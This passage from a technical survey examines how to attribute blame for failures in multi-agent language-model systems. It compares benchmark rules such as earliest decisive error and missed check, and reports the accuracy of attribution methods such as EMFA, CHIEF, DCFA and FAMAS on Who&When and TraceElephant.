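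Neither Triantafyllou and colleagues nor Triantafyllou and Radanovic prove a comparable result for degrees of responsibility. The evidence for RA-MCTS is experimental and does not give an $\epsilon$ for a new case. Closeness is also not a natural standard for the two requirements on causes, because an action is either taken in the same information state or it is not.

Counterfactual Eligibility holds even if the search is interrupted, provided that the model and context are right. RA-MCTS compares the agents' information states each time it tests a set of changes, so it never places an ineligible action in a cause. An interrupted search can, however, violate Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, as the bodyguard's case shows.

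An investigator could fix this with modest extra computation by checking every smaller combination within each reported cause and its contingency. For four actions with five alternatives each, this takes at most $4 \cdot 5 + 6 \cdot 25 + 4 \cdot 125 = 670$ further runs. The Chockler–Halpern degree is the highest ratio over all genuine causes, so if every reported cause is genuine, an incomplete search cannot overstate any agent's degree. Blackstone consistency gives blame scores the same one-sided protection against unknown policies. The extra checks would not protect an agent from a wrong guess about the chance events, because a cause that passes every check in a sampled context may not have been a cause in the actual run.

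## Finding the responsible agent when a team of language models fails

When a team of language models fails, it usually leaves little more than a text log. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools, such as a web browser, and the agents take turns adding messages. An investigator has no table of transition probabilities and cannot list an agent's alternative actions, because these include every text it could have written. Since 2025, researchers have therefore worked on the narrower task of reading a failed run's log and naming the one agent and the one step at fault.

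### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, posed this task and defined the right answer to it. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the resulting run, the mistake is a decisive error when

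$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

A decisive error is a but-for cause that consists of a single mistaken action. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one is the answer. The but-for definition also includes the later ones, as well as larger sets of actions.

The definition is unclear about the later steps, which Zhang and colleagues say are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes all later mistakes too. Suppose one agent misspells a name at step 2, another fixes the spelling at step 3, and a third makes a fatal mistake at step 9. If we correct the misspelling and every later step is also correct, the run succeeds, so the harmless misspelling counts as the decisive error. It makes more sense to let the later agents respond as they normally would. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) state the rule this way in *Error-Propagation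 Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

Who&When, the benchmark introduced with the rule, contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the agent and step at fault. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled a team for the specific question, and the logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs several specialists, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

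### A missed check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark of 220 failed runs, called TraceElephant. The step at fault is the one at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ ends in failure}\}.$$

The agent that acted at the step where the run became unrecoverable is responsible. If a later agent had the job of catching an earlier mistake, the run was still recoverable until that agent missed it.

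A made-up log shows how the two rules differ:

1. A manager asks for a short history of a bridge, including the year it opened.
2. A writer invents the year.
3. A formatter adds headings.
4. A verifier, whose instructions are to check every date, approves the text without looking anything up.
5. The manager submits it, and the answer is wrong.

Both mistakes are decisive errors. If the writer had found the right year, the verifier would have approved a correct text, and if the verifier had rejected the invented year, the writer would have looked it up. The writer is at fault under the first rule because its error came first, but the verifier is at fault under the second because the run could still have succeeded until step 4.

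Under the information-state definition, the two agents' actions are separate causes of the failure. Correcting either action alone is enough to prevent the failure, and doing so does not change that agent's information.

| | Writer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | at fault | not at fault |
| Missed check | not at fault | at fault |
| Information-state definition, largest $m/k$ | 1 | 1 |
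| Information-state definition, every cause equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An operator who repairs only the agent at fault under one of the benchmark rules will leave the other unchanged. If the operator repairs only the writer, it may still make an occasional mistake, which the verifier will pass. A repaired verifier will catch more invented facts, but the writer will go on producing them.

Counting faults over many logs does not solve this problem, although Zhang and colleagues found their methods more useful for such counts than for single runs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. But a verifier always acts after the mistakes it misses, so the earliest-error rule assigns the fault to another agent whenever correcting the original mistake would have been enough. A verifier that never rejects anything could therefore have no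 faults counted against it. Under the missed-check rule, the writer can be the one with no faults. That rule also clears the first of two verifiers that both pass the same fabrication, because the run is still recoverable until the second one fails.

The formula and the explanation that Chen and colleagues give can also assign fault to different agents. In the explanation, a later agent takes over the fault only if checking was explicitly its job, but the formula has no term for an agent's job. Suppose the verifier approves everything. Then no feasible continuation after step 2 leads to success, so the writer is at fault under the formula and the verifier is at fault under the explanation. Or suppose the manager might have noticed the wrong year by luck. Then failure was not inevitable until step 5, and the manager is responsible under the formula, although nobody had asked it to check dates.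 The annotators have to decide both what each agent could have done and what it should have done, but the formula covers only what it could have done.

### Two mistakes that both need correcting

The earliest-error rule can also fail to return any answer. Suppose a team has to calculate a town's population density. One researcher reports the wrong population, and a second reports the wrong area. A third agent divides the figures correctly but cannot check them.

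| Corrected | Population | Area in km² | Density per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither figure | 100,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| only the population | 120,000 | 50 | 2,400 |
| only the area | 100,000 | 40 | 2,500 |
| both figures | 120,000 | 40 | 3,000 |

The right answer is 3,000, and correcting only one of the two agents' mistakes does not produce it. No step is therefore a decisive error, even though the run failed. The instructions for Who&When still required the annotators to choose one agent for every run.

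If the rule is read literally, correcting the first researcher also corrects everything that follows, so the first researcher is at fault. The missed-check rule gives the same result, unless one counts an error in the area that happens to cancel the error in the population. The missed-check rule always identifies a step, because a failed run has no continuation after its last step. If the researchers had reported in the opposite order, the other one would have been at fault. This violates symmetry, because the two mistakes contribute to the failure in the same way and differ only in their order.

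*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction would fix. The decisive error is then the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most. In the example, correcting the population reduces the gap from 1,000 to 600, and correcting the area reduces it to 500, so the second researcher is at fault. This requires a measure of partial failure, because the two researchers tie if answers are only marked right or wrong. Even with such a measure, the definition assigns all the fault to one researcher, however small the difference between the gaps.

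Their method, also called DCFA, does not compare single corrections. A language model writes a corrected version of every step. The method then corrects the first $i$ steps, keeps the rest of the log and asks a model to predict the outcome. $S_i$ is the similarity in meaning between this predicted outcome and the right answer, and the score for step $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}.$$

This is how much correcting the step adds when all earlier steps are already correct. The Shapley value averages this gain over every order in which the steps could be corrected, whereas DCFA uses only the order in the log. The next table shows the effect of this difference, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

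| | First mistake, DCFA score | Second mistake, DCFA score | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and verifier | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two researchers | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If correcting either mistake would have been enough, the first mistake gets the full score. If both corrections were necessary, the second mistake gets it. The scores only select candidates, and a language model then chooses the decisive error from among them. But a mistake with a score of zero can become a candidate only if it was the method's initial guess.

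In one published case, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, a deliberately obscure programming language. The right answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". A web-browsing agent had returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. According to Wang and colleagues, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have reduced the failure but not eliminated it, while correcting step 12 had the largest effect, so DCFA attributed the failure to the assistant. An operator who relied only on that result would not learn about the incomplete web search.

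### Shared transcripts

Under the information-state definition, each researcher has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if neither can see the other's figure. If the second reads the population figure before reporting the area, its degree falls to 0, the same as for the second software reviewer who could see the first vote. This difficulty is harder to avoid with language models.

Merging the information states that the agent's policy treats alike would seldom help here. A language model computes its next-word probabilities from all the text it receives, so changing one figure in the transcript will nearly always alter those probabilities slightly.

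To apply Counterfactual Eligibility, an investigator must at least know what each agent saw in the actual run. The logs in Who&When contain the agents' outputs but not the exact instructions and message history that each agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 failures. Their own logs record the full input to every step. When they removed these inputs and the description of the system, an AI agent that searched the logs for the fault identified the right step in 17% of cases, down from 30%, and the right agent in 54%, down from 66%.

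### Tracing an error from the final answer

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it which agent and step were at fault. Zhang and colleagues call this "all-at-once". They also tried showing the model the log one step at a time until it found a mistake. All-at-once was better at naming the agent, while the step-by-step method was usually better at naming the step. On the longest logs, both methods had close to zero accuracy at naming the step.

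Newer methods first work out how information moved between the steps. EMFA, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, has five stages, in all of which a language model does most of the work:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible. For the bridge, this is the manager's submission. The model derives the requirements for a correct answer from the question alone.
2. Divide the log into subtasks and link each step to the later steps that used its information.
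3. Follow these links backward from the final answer, then read the connected steps in order and mark where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. The invented year enters at step 2, and the formatter and verifier pass it on. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. Select up to two suspects from the links and up to two from the loops.
5. For each suspect, judge whether a minimal repair of that step would have prevented the failure, and choose one.

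The third stage helps when a later agent corrected a mistake, since the error disappears before it reaches the answer. It does not settle the case of the writer and the verifier. EMFA treats a later wrong step as only carrying an earlier error unless it introduces a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes "a consequential control decision", and the verifier's approval could reasonably count as such a decision. EMFA also gives the model rules for separating an agent that introduced an error from those that executed or passed on its work, so the attribution depends partly on conventions that the designers wrote into the method.

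CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, builds a more detailed graph that records each agent's observations, thoughts, actions and results in every subtask. A language model writes a standard for each subtask, and CHIEF works backward through the subtasks that fell short, then through their agents and steps. It then tries to separate original errors from their consequences. It blames the planner if the planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and the executor if the executor keeps failing while the planner tries new approaches. CHIEF also ignores any deviation from which the team later recovered.

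The graph accounts for only part of CHIEF's accuracy. On the Magentic-One runs, the complete method identified the right step in 29% of cases, compared with 19% for reading the graph without the later stages and 5% for all-at-once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for a single root cause and that they have not tested it on failures that build up from several small deviations.

### Starting from the type of error

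*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the search and allows several agents to be responsible. It turns each error type on a list into a hypothesis about the run, such as that some agent departed from the task requirements. A language model reads the whole log and decides whether it supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model then names the responsible agent or agents only if the log supports the hypothesis.

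The result is a set of pairs, each containing an agent and an error type. If the list includes suitable error types, the method could identify both the writer and the verifier, or both researchers. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026), which uses a small neural network designed for graphs, also defines the task as finding the faulty agents, rather than just one, and their error types.

Qiao and colleagues score their method with F1, which combines the share of named agents that are responsible with the share of responsible agents that the method names. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the F1 score for identifying agents rose from 41.3 to 53.6 on Aegis-Bench, a benchmark that allows several responsible agents per run, but fell from 53.1 to 49.1 on Who&When. Who&When marks one agent per run, so correctly naming a second would count as an error, which may explain part of the fall.

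Scores for complete pairs were far lower, reaching about 7.5 on Aegis-Bench without extra training and 12.2 with the best specially trained model. The method also does not divide responsibility among the agents it names or test whether correcting any of them would have changed the result, so it could list an agent for a mistake that made no difference.

### Current accuracy

The table shows published results on Who&When, as the percentage of runs in which a method named the marked agent or step. Some methods received the correct answer to the team's question, which an operator may not have. FAMAS repeats the failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. Wang and colleagues report its results alongside those for CHIEF.

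| Method | Correct answer supplied | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | no | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All-at-once | no | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| CHIEF | no | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | no | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF | yes | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| FAMAS | yes | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
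| DCFA (best model for each column) | yes | not given | 24.1 | not given | 53.2 |

When methods are not given the correct answer, EMFA has the highest step accuracy in both groups. Liao and colleagues call this the state of the art, although their comparison omits DCFA and excludes FAMAS because it needs the answer. When the answer is available, FAMAS has the highest step accuracy on the long Magentic-One runs, but it uses about 432,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

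Small differences in this table mean little. There are only 58 Magentic-One runs, and EMFA correctly names the step in just two more of them than CHIEF, and the agent in one more. The sampling error on a share of about one third is roughly 12 percentage points in either direction.

The methods also used different language models, GPT-4o for EMFA and DeepSeek-V3.2 for CHIEF. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell from 32.8% to 24.6%, below CHIEF's. Part of EMFA's lead may therefore come from the model, or from how well the prompts suit it.

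On TraceElephant, the best method that Chen and colleagues tested identified the right agent in 66.7% of runs and the right step in 33.3% when given the correct answer. These figures can't be compared with those for Who&When because the two benchmarks use different rules for assigning responsibility. A method that always applied the earliest-error rule correctly would get every case like the bridge wrong on TraceElephant.

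In the Magentic-One runs of TraceElephant, early mistakes were much harder to find than late ones. Step accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An operator who relied on such a method would tend to miss planning faults and notice execution faults.

### What the annotators agreed on

All these percentages measure agreement with human labels. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs of Who&When. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three settled those by discussion.

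The experts' written instructions also differed from the published definition: when several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the one with the "most serious mistake", not the one with the earliest decisive error. They judged this from the logs, without rerunning anything. A method can therefore match the labels by learning what experts consider serious, even if it is poor at predicting what a correction would have achieved.

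Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, to measure how well the experts labelling TraceElephant agreed before any discussion. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts disagreed fairly often about the step even though they had the full logs and the same rule, and the final labels record a consensus they reached afterwards. Low step accuracy may partly reflect cases in which a second expert would also have chosen a different step.

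### Whether anyone ran the counterfactual

The decisive-error rule depends on what would have happened after a correction, but most methods never make the correction. In EMFA's final stage, a language model judges whether a repair would have worked, and Liao and colleagues state that this is an assessment, not a replay. CHIEF also relies on the log alone. DCFA writes out the corrected steps, but a language model still predicts the outcome. FAMAS does run the team again, but it compares whole runs instead of correcting a chosen step.

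*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses reruns to produce training data. It trains a filter to flag abnormal steps, partly on replays with verified outcomes, then passes the flagged parts of the log to an existing attribution method. Across six such methods, the filter improved accuracy by 11.2% in identifying the responsible agent and 7.7% in identifying the step. The replays help the filter learn what a normal run looks like, but they do not test whether correcting the identified step would have made the failed run succeed.

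Chen and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their best method proposes up to three suspects, each with a description of what the agent should have produced. It reruns the team up to the suspected step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. If the behaviour improves and the old problem does not return, this supports the suspicion. The method raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%, compared with reading the log alone.

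The method stops after three steps because, in the researchers' experience, many failures come from the design of the whole system, and correcting a step may not make a long run succeed. They therefore claim only to test a step's local effect. This reason for stopping is also evidence against the earliest-error rule. If correcting one step often fails to make a run succeed, many logs may contain no decisive error, even though every log in the benchmarks is labeled with a culprit.

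The rerun differs from the interventions in a structural causal model in two further ways. It changes the agent's input instead of its action, so the agent makes the corrected decision on different information, which Counterfactual Eligibility would not allow for an action in a cause. The agents also make new random choices, so the result describes a new run instead of the one under study.

A full test would have to let the corrected run finish. One success would prove little, because the same team can fail at a task and succeed on the next attempt without any correction. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, with several attempts at each task, and 160 succeeded. An investigator would therefore need to restart the team many times from the suspected step, with and without the correction, and compare how often it succeeds. Some of those reruns would have to correct both steps at once to detect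 a case like that of the two researchers.
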